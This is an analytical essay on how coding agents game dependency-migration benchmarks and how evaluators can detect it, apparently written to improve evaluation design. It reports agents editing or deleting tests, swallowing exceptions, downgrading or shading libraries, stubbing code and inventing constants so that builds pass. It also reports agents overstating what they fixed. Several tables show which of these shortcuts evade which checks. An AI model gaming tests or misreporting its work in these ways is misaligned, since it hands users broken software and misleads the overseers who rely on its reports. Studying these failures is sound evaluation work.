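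In the bicycle shop example, running the original test would expose all four edits because it would fail. Checking whether the original assertion line is missing is less reliable. This catches the loosened comparison, but not the copied output, which changes only the line that defines `expected`, or the mock, which leaves the assertion unchanged. A more thorough comparison could trace where each expected value comes from, but it would still flag ArcadeDB's correct edit, and somebody would have to decide which edits are justified.

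### Asking a model to review the edits

The reviewer could be another language model. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, instructs its reviewer to look for overridden comparisons and for swallowed exceptions that turn failures into passes. The reviewer may use the agent's own messages only as supporting evidence.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a project's integration tests. The agent deleted one test it had failed to convert, then reported that the integration tests were converted. A reviewer who read only that summary would have missed the deletion. Using an automated judge, Zhang found severe overselling of this general kind in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions.

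Reviewers with the full record also miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two models look for it in runs that had passed the impossible tasks. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. These rates cover every cheating method, and newer reviewers may well do better.

One of the misses involved a task much like a migration. The model had to make Django, a web framework, use the current names for two MySQL options instead of the deprecated ones. The altered test passed only if the deprecated name took priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 first gave priority to the new name, then reversed the order after the test failed, citing backward compatibility. The reviewing model accepted this. In a real migration the excuse would be even more convincing, because keeping old callers working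 is often part of the task.

A reviewer could ask the agent to cite a documented change for every expectation it alters. The agent could cite the upgrade guide for ArcadeDB but would find nothing to cite for the bicycle shop. This won't settle every case, because release notes omit some changes and agents don't reliably read them. In Luo and colleagues' best-performing configuration, the agent looked up documentation in only 18 of 203 runs.

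Letting the agent report a bad test may also make it less likely to edit the test, though a person then has to respond. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

Mutation testing measures what tests can detect. A tool plants small faults in the production code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. The mutation score is the share of faults that make at least one test fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that mutation testing reveals assertions that don't detect changes in behaviour.

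Say a tool inserts ten faults in the code that creates and writes a rental. Four alter the bicycle's number, two rename a JSON field, and four damage the date: a wrong year, a wrong day, a swapped day and month, and a missing date. The original due-date test, run on Java 8, catches all ten. The loosened test scores 2 out of 10, catching only the wrong year and the missing date, because the other eight faults leave "2024" in the output.

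The tests with the swallowed exception and the mock catch none of the 10 mutations. The test with the copied output catches all 10 because it compares the whole string, so it fails on any further change, even though the expected string is already wrong. Mutation testing can show that an assertion has become weaker, but not that its expected value is correct.

The table compares the checks. The last row is a legitimate edit, so a check that flags it gives a false positive.

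| Edit to the test | Name and count rules | Original test restored | Search for missing assertion lines | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser comparison | Miss it | Catches it | Catches it | Falls to 2 of 10 |
| Expected value copied from new output | Miss it | Catches it | Misses it | Stays at 10 of 10 |
| Swallowed exception | Miss it | Catches it | Misses it, unless indentation counts | Falls to 0 of 10 |
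| Mock in place of Gson | Miss it | Catches it | Misses it | Falls to 0 of 10 |
| ArcadeDB's corrected overflow test | Accept it | False alarm | False alarm | Should hold steady |

A project-wide score can hide a weakened test. If a tool plants 1,000 faults in a larger program and the original suite catches 800, loosening one test in this way makes the suite miss eight of those, and the score drops from 80% to 79.2%. An evaluator should therefore compare scores test by test, using faults in code that the migration did not change. Some planted faults don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them, but they affect both sides of the comparison equally.

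The main drawback is computing time. With 100 faults and a test suite that takes one minute, scoring a repository before and after its migration takes 200 minutes. For the 300 repositories in MigrationBench's smaller dataset, this takes 1,000 hours for each agent tested, or a little over half that if the evaluator saves the "before" scores. Running only the tests that reach each fault would reduce the time further.

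## Keeping the old library version or the old build target

The original tests already pass with the old library, so an agent that keeps that library can pass them all without editing any.

The change can be as small as one version number. The Java project billy produces PDF files with the library Apache FOP, and its code called `FopFactory.newInstance()` with no arguments. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes how billy stopped compiling when its build file moved from version 1.0 of the library to version 2.2, where the method requires an argument. The proper repair is to pass the method a base directory. The shortcut is to change `2.2` back to `1.0` in `pom.xml`, after which the project builds as before.

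### Ways to leave the old version in place

The simplest shortcut is to leave the declared version unchanged, as agents did in some of the 154 failed DepBench runs that Luo and colleagues labelled "no upgrade attempted". An agent can also upgrade only partway. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 307 upgrades that fix known security holes. One agent was told to move a Spring Boot package to 3.5.15 but stopped at 2.7.18. By convention, the first number in a version (the major version) goes up when a release may break code that uses the library, so stopping at 2.7.18 avoids the breaking changes in version 3 but also misses some of the security fixes.

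In a downgrade, the agent raises the version, sees the build fail, and restores the old version. The final diff may then be empty, so only the trajectory shows that the agent tried the upgrade.

Maintainers hold versions back too. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research, lists pinning a dependency at one version as one of their ordinary tools, and reports that JavaScript developers often narrow the range of versions they accept after a bad update. Holding a version back is sensible for a team that needs a working release today, but it doesn't fulfill a request to upgrade.

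Overriding a transitive dependency is harder to spot. A transitive dependency is a library that a project gets through another library. Suppose the bicycle shop adds an invoicing library that needs Gson 2.14.0. If the shop's own `pom.xml` declares Gson 2.10.1, Maven loads 2.10.1 for both, because a project's own declaration takes priority. The invoicing library will crash if it calls a method missing from 2.10.1. Maintainers use overrides to settle conflicts between libraries or to force a newer, safer version. They can also exclude a transitive dependency, but the review warns that this may crash the program if something still needs it.

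A Python lock file, which records the exact version of every package, can list different versions of a package for different interpreters. Pasiunaite and colleagues found agents using this when a fixed release needed a newer Python than the project targeted. The agent locked the fixed release for newer interpreters only, so the new version appeared in the lock file while the project's own interpreter kept getting the vulnerable one.

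Shading packs a copy of a library into a project's own package under changed names. A build plugin can rewrite `com.google.gson` as `bikeshop.internal.gson` throughout the compiled classes, so that the program can use the old Gson and a new one together. Maintainers accept this when two of their libraries need incompatible versions of a third. An agent could use it to declare the new version while the program keeps calling the old one. Copying the library's source files into `src/main/java` has the same effect and needs no plugin. Developers sometimes do this with a small or abandoned library, and must then apply its security fixes themselves.

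The build target is a separate setting. Java 17's compiler can still produce classes for Java 8 if `pom.xml` sets `maven.compiler.release` to 8, and Java 17 will run them. This does not fix the bicycle shop's crash, because the restriction on reflection depends on the Java version that runs the program, not the build target. It can, however, hide other problems. For example, Java 11 removed the package `javax.xml.bind`, which converts objects to XML. With the release set to 8, the compiler checks the code against Java 8's list of classes, so an import from that package still compiles. The program fails on Java 17 only when it tries to use the missing class, and a test suite with little coverage may never run that code. Libraries such as Gson are built for the old target so that they work for users on Java 8, but that reason doesn't apply to an application that runs only on Java 17.

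Some maintainers use launch flags such as `--add-opens` as a stopgap. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, treat these flags as routine. They had 192 dormant Java repositories that worked in their original environment but failed on Java 21. Before giving any to an agent, they raised the language levels, updated build plugins, added `--add-opens`, and renamed `javax` packages to `jakarta`. These changes were enough for 70 repositories, and the other 122 still failed.

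### Reading the Java version from compiled classes

All of these pass the compile-and-test check. MigrationBench adds two version checks that inspect what Maven produces or resolves rather than the text of `pom.xml`.

The seventh and eighth bytes of every compiled Java class file hold its major version number, which is 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17. After the build, the evaluator opens the class files in each module's `target/classes` directory and requires this number to be 61.

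Liu and colleagues use the same header when they choose repositories, and accept only those whose classes have version 52 when built on Java 8. They check the header because it records the setting that took effect. A project can set its Java version in several places, including three properties, the compiler plugin's settings and a parent build file, so an agent could change one and miss another that overrides it.

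Most projects can pass this check honestly with little work, since replacing each hard-coded 8 with 17 may be enough. The check therefore mostly catches agents that forgot the setting or lowered it again to get past a compiler error.

The number 61 identifies only the class format the compiler wrote, so it doesn't show what the code calls. If the agent copies Gson 2.10.1's source into the project, the compiler turns it into new classes marked 61, and the check can't distinguish the old code from the rest. The check also misses shading, because the plugin normally adds the old classes when Maven packages the final JAR, and the evaluator reads only `target/classes`. Libraries that Maven downloads stay in their own JARs, so the check doesn't cover them either. It also can't detect launch flags, because class files don't record them.

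A check on the build target can also raise false alarms. Gson's own repository would fail it, because its maintainers deliberately compile the main code for Java 8.

### Reading the resolved dependency tree

The other check covers libraries. The command `mvn dependency:tree` prints every library that Maven has settled on, including the transitive ones, with its version. For the bicycle shop, one line would read:

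`com.google.code.gson:gson:jar:2.10.1:compile`

The evaluator checks these versions against a list of the 240 most common libraries in the 300-repository dataset. Each library must be at its latest stable major version on Maven Central as of November 2024. Liu and colleagues call a migration maximal if it passes this check as well as the minimal criteria.

VulnBump shows why the dependency tree is a better source than the build file. One of its baselines uses no model and only sets the named package to the recommended version. This failed on 163 of the 307 upgrades, and in 75 of those the vulnerable code was still reachable through another path. The usual cause was that a shared file set the versions of a family of packages together, and the baseline updated only one of them. The edited line in the build file was correct in these cases, but the project still loaded old code.

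The tree check catches an unchanged version, a downgrade and a transitive override, but only if the library is on the list and the major version is wrong. It misses the bicycle shop case because Gson 2.10.1 and 2.14.0 have the same major version. The list also goes out of date. VulnBump's tasks already include moves to Spring Boot 4, which didn't exist in November 2024, so an agent that stops at Spring Boot 3 today would still pass the check.

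A library outside the 240 can stay at any version. This gap matters most for rare or in-house libraries, which an agent is also least likely to know how to upgrade. Renamed libraries cause a related problem. The logging library Log4j 1 has the Maven name `log4j:log4j`, but its successor has a different name, so a project on the last release of `log4j:log4j` has the newest version under that name and is still badly out of date. The list would need a special entry to catch this.

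The tree check doesn't detect copied source because Maven no longer treats the code as a library. If the agent deletes Gson from `pom.xml`, the tree has no Gson line to compare. The agent can also declare Gson 2.14.0, so that the tree shows the version the evaluator expects, while the program imports the copied classes instead.

The check can detect a shaded library if one of the project's own modules shades it during the build, because that module must first declare the old library as a dependency, and the dependency tree lists it there. If the agent instead adds an already shaded JAR, the tree lists only that JAR's name.

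The table applies both checks to the bicycle shop, on the assumption of a stricter list that requires Gson 2.14.0 exactly.

| What the agent leaves behind | When maintainers accept it | Class-version check | Dependency-tree check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gson 2.10.1 still declared, or put back | To postpone a breaking release | Misses it | Catches it |
| Transitive Gson held at 2.10.1 | To settle a conflict between libraries | Misses it | Catches it |
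| Gson 2.10.1's source copied into the project | Small or abandoned libraries | Misses it | Misses it |
| A ready-made JAR with the old Gson shaded inside | Two libraries need incompatible versions | Misses it | Misses it |
| Build target set to Java 8 | Libraries with users on Java 8 | Catches it | Misses it |
| `--add-opens` in tests and at launch | As a stopgap | Misses it | Misses it |

An evaluator could catch more copied libraries without much trouble. A migration that adds dozens of new files to `src/main/java` is easy to notice, and comparing those files with the old library's published source would show whether they were copied. Maven can also list the libraries that a project declares but never uses, which would reveal a new version of Gson declared only to pass the check. Shaded classes take more work because renaming changes their contents, so an exact comparison fails and the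 evaluator would have to compare the structure of the methods instead. A test of behaviour that only the new version shows, such as ArcadeDB's overflow test, catches the old library even if it has been renamed.

### How often agents keep old versions

Liu and colleagues compared their basic agent with four other methods on the same 300 repositories. All the agents used the same model and had a limit of 80 turns. OpenRewrite upgrades Java code by fixed rules, without a language model.

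| Method | Minimal migration | Maximal migration | Average model calls per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 16.33% | 2.00% | None |
| Basic agent | 71.67% | 15.33% | 33.7 |
| Agent told to update all libraries | Not tested | 45.67% | 49.2 |
| The same, with a version lookup tool | Not tested | 53.33% | 59.2 |
| Libraries raised beforehand, agent repairs the rest | Not tested | 53.33% | 52.6 |

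The basic agent succeeds on 215 repositories, but only on 46 when current major versions are required. In the other 169, about four out of five of its successes, the program ran on Java 17 with at least one listed library behind its current major version. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent avoided the harder work in those cases.

The prompt may explain why the basic agent keeps old library versions. It asks for a move to Java 17, doesn't mention libraries, and lets the agent stop once the build succeeds. An agent that leaves a working library alone has done what the prompt asked, and many developers would prefer the smaller change.

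To test this, Liu and colleagues added one sentence telling the agent to update all dependencies in `pom.xml` to their latest versions that support Java 17, and maximal successes rose from 46 to 137. Because some releases came out after the model's training data ended, they also gave the agent a tool to search for the right version of each library, which added another 23 successes. More than half of the 169-repository gap therefore came from not asking for the updates, and a further part from the model's lack of information about newer releases.

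A gap between minimal and maximal successes can appear without any evasion. OpenRewrite applies a fixed recipe for Java 17 and has no reward to optimize, yet only 6 of its 49 minimal successes were also maximal.

Even with the lookup tool, the agent completed 55 fewer maximal migrations than the basic agent completed minimal ones. Some of that gap could come from agents giving up on an upgrade and restoring the old version, but much of it is probably because upgrading every library breaks more code. On a more typical sample of 283 repositories from the full dataset, the method that upgrades the libraries beforehand reached 72.79%.

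That method's prompt also tells the agent not to downgrade the libraries to versions compatible with Java 8. Liu and colleagues evidently expected that agents might try this, since an agent starts with a possibly broken build and could often fix it by restoring the old version numbers. They don't report how often agents did so despite the instruction. The same set-up scored 22.33% with Qwen3-Coder and 6.33% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the failures could include both downgrades and genuine attempts at repair that didn't work.

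VulnBump better measures whether agents keep the old version after a clear request to replace it. Pasiunaite and colleagues work at Snyk, which sells the vulnerability scanner they used and one of the agents they compared. After each run, they copied the project to a fresh container, installed its dependencies, scanned it again, built it, and ran the tests that had passed before. They configured the scanner to ignore the project's policy file so that an agent couldn't hide a vulnerability by listing it as an exception.

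The three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 92.8% to 93.8% of the upgrades when the checks covered only installation, build and tests. When the checks also included the scan, Snyk's own agent passed 90.2%, Claude Code with Snyk's scan results passed 77.5%, and Claude Code without them passed 59.6%.

Pasiunaite and colleagues call leaving a vulnerability in place instead of making a risky upgrade "avoidance". Without the scan results, Claude Code had no target version, and it left the vulnerability in place in 92 of 307 attempts, by their count of root causes. When the prompt included the target version, the number fell to 40, or 13%. In 13 of these 40 attempts, it chose a version that was still vulnerable. In 15, the old code remained reachable by another path, and in 12, it made no upgrade or reversed one.

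A missing instruction can't explain those 40, because the prompt named both the package and the version. But they may not be deliberate either. An agent that pins one transitive package may have made an honest attempt that fell short, and one that reverses an upgrade may have judged a working project more important. Transcripts would help to distinguish these cases from deliberate avoidance, but Pasiunaite and colleagues did not keep Claude Code's. So 13% is best read as an upper limit on deliberate avoidance in this set-up. The figure could be quite different on other projects, because each agent had only one attempt per upgrade and three repositories supplied 27% of the tasks.

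An agent's own report can't replace the scan. In 70 of its 124 failures without Snyk's results, Claude Code claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that the scan still found. Many of these claims may have been sincere, since it had no scanner to check its fixes and vulnerability databases sometimes disagree.

Agents also pick old versions when they have nothing to gain by it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 53,277 dependency changes in pull requests written by agents. When agents introduced a vulnerable version, reaching a patched release took a major upgrade in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% when humans did. These were ordinary coding tasks, not upgrade tests, so stale knowledge or habit seems a more likely cause than evasion.

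### No documented case of shading or copying

There appears to be no published case of an agent shading an old library, or copying its source into a project, to pass a library-upgrade check. The closest examples come from whole-stack rewrites, where agents have wrapped the old code in a thin layer of code in the new language.

Pasiunaite and colleagues list a root cause for every failed attempt, and none is a copied library. This is weak evidence that agents don't copy old libraries into projects, because the scanner used in the study works from the project's declared dependencies and would probably have counted a successful copy as a pass. MigrationBench's tree check could miss copies for the same reason. Anyone could look for them by searching the published trajectories for new files whose package names or contents match a known library.

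Agents may also have had little reason to copy a library, because changing the version number back takes one line and passes the basic compile-and-test check. Copying is worth the effort only when the evaluator checks the version and the new one is hard to use. An agent trained against a dependency-tree check would face those conditions.

### Fixing the version outside the agent's reach

An evaluator can set the library version beforehand and prevent the agent from changing it, instead of checking the version afterwards. In Byam, Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues do this with tasks from BUMP, a collection of 571 Java upgrades that each break a build. The new version is already in `pom.xml` when the model starts each task.

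The model receives a Java file that no longer compiles and the compiler's error message. The fullest prompt adds the line that caused the error, a list of relevant differences between the two library versions, and instructions to reason step by step. It includes the instruction "you can only work on the client code", meaning the project's own code, not the library's. The model returns a complete replacement file, which Byam substitutes for the original. Byam repeats this for each broken file and runs the build and tests.

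The prompt's restriction hardly matters because the model has no tools. It can't open `pom.xml`, add a module or install a package, and Byam accepts only replacements for the files that failed. For billy, the model made the required change, replacing the call with `FopFactory.newInstance(new File(".").toURI())`.

The best model, o3-mini, fully repaired 28 of 103 builds (27%). In the builds that still failed, it fixed 741 of 955 compilation errors. These results come from small 2025 models given one attempt at each file, so they are weak evidence of what the format allows now. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also asks the model for a source patch in a single call and applies the version change itself. With GPT-5.5 and a digest of the library's release notes, it reached 89.5% on 95 major upgrades.

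Tests are still needed even when the library version is locked. In one of Byam's tasks, an update to the logging library Logback stopped a project from compiling. The model got it to compile with the new version by replacing a Logback class with a more general interface, but a test then showed that the program never sent its log messages to the expected place.

The main drawback is that many real migrations need changes to the build. BUMP has 243 upgrades that fail at compilation, and Reyes and colleagues had to drop 140 of them. In 78 the project needed a different Java version, in 8 a setting treated warnings as errors, and in the rest the new library conflicted with others in the build file. Editing Java code can't solve any of these problems. The bicycle shop migration consists entirely of two edits to `pom.xml`, so an evaluator who made them first would leave the agent nothing to do.

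Lin and colleagues keep the version fixed while giving agents their usual tools. Each agent gets a repository and an environment with the new libraries already installed, and has to repair the source. The instructions forbid installing packages and editing tests or dependency files, but all four systems that ran on Claude Code sometimes edited tests anyway. When Lin and colleagues removed those edits, the four systems' success rates on 193 Python repositories were between 19.7% and 24.4%.

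The researchers then had the sandbox block the forbidden actions during the run. One of the four systems, using the model Kimi K2.5, repaired 41.5% of the repositories under the block, so it was capable of far more real repairs than it had made when the shortcut was available. This comparison mainly concerns test edits, and each system ran only once per repository, but the same block covers dependency files.

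A third design lets the agent edit the whole project and then discards most of its changes. Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used this design in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, where they asked agents to write a small program that rewrites a project's code to work with a new library version. The study defines changing the version string in `pom.xml` instead of transforming the code as one form of cheating. It doesn't count these cases separately, so their frequency is unknown.

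To close this route, the evaluator takes only the finished program, applies it to the original broken project, and builds the result outside the agent's session. This discards any changes the agent made to `pom.xml` by hand. The program itself could still edit the build file, so the study also rejects programs that do.

None of these designs stops an agent from deleting the code that needs the library. In billy, deleting the call to FOP would also fix the compilation error and leave the new version in `pom.xml`.

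## Deleting or stubbing production code

Removing the code that the new version breaks fully meets the migration condition, because no remaining code needs the old version. It fails the preservation condition, but the compile-and-test check detects this only if a test depended on the removed code.

Suppose the bicycle shop's program has a second module, `reports`, which writes the list of overdue bicycles as XML. It uses `javax.xml.bind`, a package that Java 11 removed, so it doesn't compile on Java 17. Its one test generates the report and checks only that the result isn't null. The proper fix is to add two libraries to the build file, one with the missing interfaces and one that implements them.

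The easiest way to avoid migrating the `reports` module is to delete the line `<module>reports</module>` from the top-level `pom.xml`. Maven then ignores the module, but its source files stay in the repository, so someone browsing the project could think it was still in use. The agent could also delete the report class along with its test.

A stub keeps the method and drops the work:

```java
String overdueXml(List<Rental> rentals) {
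    return "<overdue/>";
}
```

The test passes because the string isn't null, and the screen never shows an overdue bicycle again.

Catching and logging the error often starts from a half-finished repair. If the agent adds the interfaces but not the implementation, the code compiles and then throws a `JAXBException` whenever it runs. The agent can silence this:

```java
String overdueXml(List<Rental> rentals) {
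    try {
        return marshal(rentals);
    } catch (JAXBException e) {
        log.warn("Could not write overdue report", e);
        return "<overdue/>";
    }
}
```

A reviewer may well approve this, since careful programmers also log errors so that one bad report doesn't stop the whole program. Here, though, the error happens on every call.

Dropping the module or deleting the class removes one test from the build, so MigrationBench's count rule catches both changes. The stub and the logged exception leave the test, its name and the total number of tests unchanged. If `reports` had no tests, none of the four changes would affect Maven's test totals.

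### The missing component in ddd-leaven-v2

One FreshBrew run ended in the same state as the logged exception, although the agent wrote no `catch` block. OpenAI's o3-mini had to move ddd-leaven-v2, a sample business application, to Java 17. The application uses Spring, a framework that creates a program's components, called beans, and passes them to the code that needs them. One bean, `OrderShipmentStatusTrackerSaga`, is a saga, which follows a business process through several events. Judging by its name, it tracks the shipping of orders.

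The agent fixed every compilation error by updating dependencies in `pom.xml`. After the move to new versions of Spring and Java, however, Spring could no longer find the saga. When the application tried to retrieve it during a test, Spring threw a `NoSuchBeanDefinitionException`. The application's own event publisher caught the exception, logged it and continued, so the exception never reached JUnit and the test passed. The agent treated the successful build as a sign that the migration was finished.

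May and colleagues present this as reward hacking. It looks more like an unfinished migration, because the agent removed nothing and the code that swallowed the exception was already there. The effect on users would be the same either way, since a central piece of the business logic had stopped working. Only a drop in line coverage revealed the failure, because the tests no longer ran the code that depended on the saga. May and colleagues don't give the size of the drop.

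Comparing the test logs from before and after the migration would have been a more direct way to find the fault. An exception that appears only on Java 17 is worth investigating even if every test passes. Banning all logged exceptions wouldn't work, because many good tests trigger errors on purpose.

### FreshBrew's coverage rule

FreshBrew uses test coverage to catch this kind of loss. May and colleagues found 1,746 projects that broke on Java 17 among the 30,000 most-starred Maven repositories on GitHub, and could measure line coverage for 1,214 of them. Only 284 reached the required 50%, and 228 of those had a suitable licence. The benchmark's projects are therefore unusually well tested.

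To succeed, a migrated project must compile, pass its tests under `mvn verify`, and lose no more than five percentage points of line coverage compared with Java 8. A project that started at 70% therefore needs at least 65%. JaCoCo, a Java coverage tool, measures the percentage of lines across all modules that run during the tests.

The prompt forbids deleting tests but permits source code changes in general, so an agent that drops a module has broken no explicit instruction. The coverage rule is supposed to deal with such cases. May and colleagues argue that deleting either failing tests or a troublesome module would lower the measured coverage.

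May and colleagues based the five-point limit on an audit of 50 migration attempts, each of which they classified as legitimate refactoring or reward hacking. The legitimate attempts all lost less than 2.5 points of coverage, while the reward hacking attempts showed larger and more variable losses. Every loss above five points came from reward hacking. But they also state that many reward hacking attempts fell below the limit, where coverage alone can't distinguish them from legitimate work. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the migration is sound.

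A limit of 2.5 points would have caught more of the shortcuts without rejecting any legitimate attempt in the audit. The higher limit is a reasonable precaution with so few cases. May and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 were legitimate. If 25 were, and none of them lost more than five points, as many as 11% of all honest migrations could still lose more than that.

Honest work can lose measured coverage by accident. JaCoCo usually attaches itself to the tests through a Surefire setting called `argLine`, which is also where an agent would put `--add-opens`. An agent that overwrites the setting instead of adding to it can detach JaCoCo, and measured coverage falls to zero even though every test still runs. This doesn't seem to have happened in the audit.

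### Did FreshBrew restore the original tests?

A benchmark can catch some deleted code by restoring the original tests before the build. If an agent deletes a class along with its tests, the restored tests don't compile and the build fails. Restoring the tests doesn't help if the agent has removed the whole module from `pom.xml`, because Maven never compiles them.

May and colleagues require all original tests to pass "without modification", but they don't mention restoring them before grading. Their case studies suggest they didn't. In the native-lib-loader run, they describe the build as passing although the agent had made a test skip itself. If the original test had been restored, it would have failed. This isn't conclusive, because that build may be the agent's own and not the graded one.

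It also affects what the "tests" score in their results means. If the tests ran as the agent left them, the score includes agents that passed by deleting or disabling the failing tests, and the coverage rule was the only protection against that.

### How many passing migrations the rule rejected

May and colleagues gave seven models the same tools for reading and writing files, running Maven and searching the web, with a limit of 100 steps. Each model had one attempt at each project. The table shows the results for Java 17, with the rule-based tool OpenRewrite for comparison. The last column is the difference between the two scores, divided by the first.

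| Model or tool | Passes tests | Passes tests and keeps coverage | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | 22.8% | 21.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 18.0% | 15.9% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

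For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coverage rule rejected about 25 projects that had passed their tests. On Java 21, it rejected 43% of DeepSeek-V3's passes, which lowered the model's success rate from 21.7% of projects to 12.4%. These 2025 success rates are far out of date as a guide to what agents can do now, and are more useful for showing how much a coverage check can change a score.

May and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the apparent successes were reward hacking. The audit supports this, since every large drop in the audit met their definition. But that definition is broad enough to include ddd-leaven-v2, so the last column is better read as the share of passing migrations that had lost something than as the share in which an agent cheated. That share is also probably too low, because it leaves out every shortcut that caused a drop of five points or less.

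OpenRewrite is an interesting comparison because it doesn't react to failing tests. The coverage rule rejected none of its passes on either Java version. But it passed the tests on only about 16 projects for Java 17, and those were probably among the easier ones. Even a tool with Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate would have no rejections in 16 passes about one time in 20.

The framework an agent runs in may matter as well as the model. When May and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in a different framework, ADK, the rule rejected 8% of its passes instead of 17%. The agent attempted each project only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

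### Deleting code can raise coverage

Coverage is a ratio, and deleting production code changes both of its parts. Take a program with 10,000 lines, of which the tests run 7,000, so coverage is 70%. FreshBrew would accept each of these changes:

| What the agent does | Lines the tests run | Total lines | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70.0% |
| Deletes a 500-line module that is 80% covered, with its tests | 6,600 | 9,500 | 69.5% |
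| Removes tests that alone cover 400 lines | 6,600 | 10,000 | 66.0% |
| Deletes 1,000 lines that no test runs | 7,000 | 9,000 | 77.8% |

An agent could make all three changes to different parts of the program. The tests would then run 6,200 of 8,500 lines, so coverage would be 72.9%, higher than at the start.

In general, let the program have *n* lines and coverage *C*, and let the agent delete *d* lines of which a share *q* were covered. Coverage changes by

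*d*(*C* − *q*) / (*n* − *d*).

The coverage percentage falls only if *q*, the coverage of the deleted code, is greater than *C*, the coverage of the whole program. In the example, an agent could delete 3,333 lines, a third of the program, from modules with 80% coverage before the percentage fell to the 65% limit. If the modules had exactly 70% coverage, the same as the program, the percentage would not change however many lines the agent deleted from them.

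High coverage makes this problem worse, because the coverage percentage becomes less sensitive to deleted code. In a 10,000-line program with 50% coverage, an agent can delete about 900 fully covered lines before coverage falls by five percentage points. With 90% coverage, it can delete 3,333. May and colleagues still had good reason to choose well-tested projects, because tests in those projects are more likely to detect a change in behaviour.

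Removing only tests is different because the total stays the same, so the limit is 5% of all lines, or 500 in this example. In a program of 100,000 lines, the limit is 5,000, which could include an entire feature. May and colleagues also found that success rates fell as projects grew, so agents were more likely to fail in the projects where the rule allows them to remove the most code.

Stubbing a method barely changes coverage. In the example, replacing a fully covered 40-line method with a single `return` lowers coverage from 70% to 69.9%. The stub counts as covered if a test still calls it.

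The rule can catch an agent that copies an old library's source into the project, a shortcut that MigrationBench's version checks miss. The copied source adds thousands of lines, most of which the project's tests never run. If the agent copied 9,000 lines into the example program and the tests ran 20% of them, coverage would fall to 46.3%.

### Dummy constants in a Python migration

TimeMachine-bench, which runs old Python projects against newer libraries, has a clear example of an agent stubbing something it couldn't migrate. The agent's editing tool blocked changes to test files, and the new libraries were already installed, so the agent could change only the production code.

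The project was byt3-m3/connector, which uses pysnmp, a library for managing network devices. A newer version of pysnmp had moved some constants from the `pysnmp.hlapi` package to `pysnmp.entity.config`. In Python, importing a name that no longer exists raises an error as soon as the file loads, so one missing constant can make every test that loads the file fail, including tests that never use the constant.

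Fujii and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the repository and tried importing from several possible new locations. When none worked, it defined dummy constants instead. The import error went away and the tests passed, but any untested code that passed those constants to pysnmp could now fail. The correct fix was to change the import path.

A coverage rule wouldn't help here. Python runs constant definitions when it loads the file, so the dummy lines count as covered.

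Fujii and colleagues report "some cases" in which Claude models put passing tests ahead of correct behaviour, but they don't count them. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99 of the 100 hand-checked tasks, and that figure presumably includes any such cases, because a task counts as solved when its tests pass. The annotator who checked the tasks was instructed to ignore possible bugs outside the existing tests and to treat a migration as complete once those tests passed. Many projects had few tests (the median was 19), and unlike May and colleagues, Fujii and colleagues set no minimum for coverage.

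Their second score, for unnecessary edits, can miss this too. It measures what share of the lines an agent changed were also changed in the human solution, without comparing their new content. An agent that replaces a broken import with a dummy constant could get a perfect score, because the human changed the same line.

The trajectories suggest that persistence makes stubs more likely. Fujii and colleagues observed that Claude models tended to keep trying to pass all the tests by any means. In one run, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b instead wrote "Time's up" and tried to abandon the task. A dummy constant hides the problem from developers, who could have seen a failing test if the model had given up.

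An evaluator could search for this shortcut automatically by listing the names that the original code imported from a library and flagging any that the migrated code defines itself. Some matches would be harmless, such as a small helper function that the library dropped and the agent rewrote, but there would usually be few enough matches for a person to read them all.

### More detailed measurements

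The simplest improvement to FreshBrew's rule is to count covered lines instead of comparing percentages. In the example program, either deleting the 500-line module or removing the tests reduces covered lines from 7,000 to 6,600, a loss of 5.7%. A rule that allowed a loss of at most 5% would reject both. It would still accept the deletion of 1,000 untested lines, so the evaluator would also need to check the total number of lines.

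Comparing coverage by module or by file is more precise. JaCoCo's reports already contain these figures, so this takes no extra test runs. A deleted module would be missing from the second report. If the 400 lines that lost their tests were all in one 500-line module with 80% coverage, that module's coverage would drop to zero, while the whole program's fell only four points. Deleted files that had no coverage would also show up, as long as the evaluator counts a missing file as a difference instead of skipping it.

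These rules would all raise more false alarms, because a new library version often lets developers delete code. If the bicycle shop had written its own date adapter, it could remove that code after moving to Gson 2.14.0, which has an adapter built in. Small files are especially prone to false alarms, because one line in a ten-line file accounts for ten percentage points. An evaluator could use file-level changes to decide which migrations need a review, and fail a migration automatically only when a whole module is lost.

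To catch deletions in code that has no tests, the evaluator can record every public class and method before the migration and check that each one still exists afterwards. For the bicycle shop, this would catch the dropped module and the deleted class, provided that the evaluator checks Maven's build output rather than the source files, which may still be there. This check suits libraries best, because other people's programs depend on their public methods. It needs exceptions for changes that the upgrade requires, such as a method whose parameter moves from a `javax` type to a `jakarta` one.

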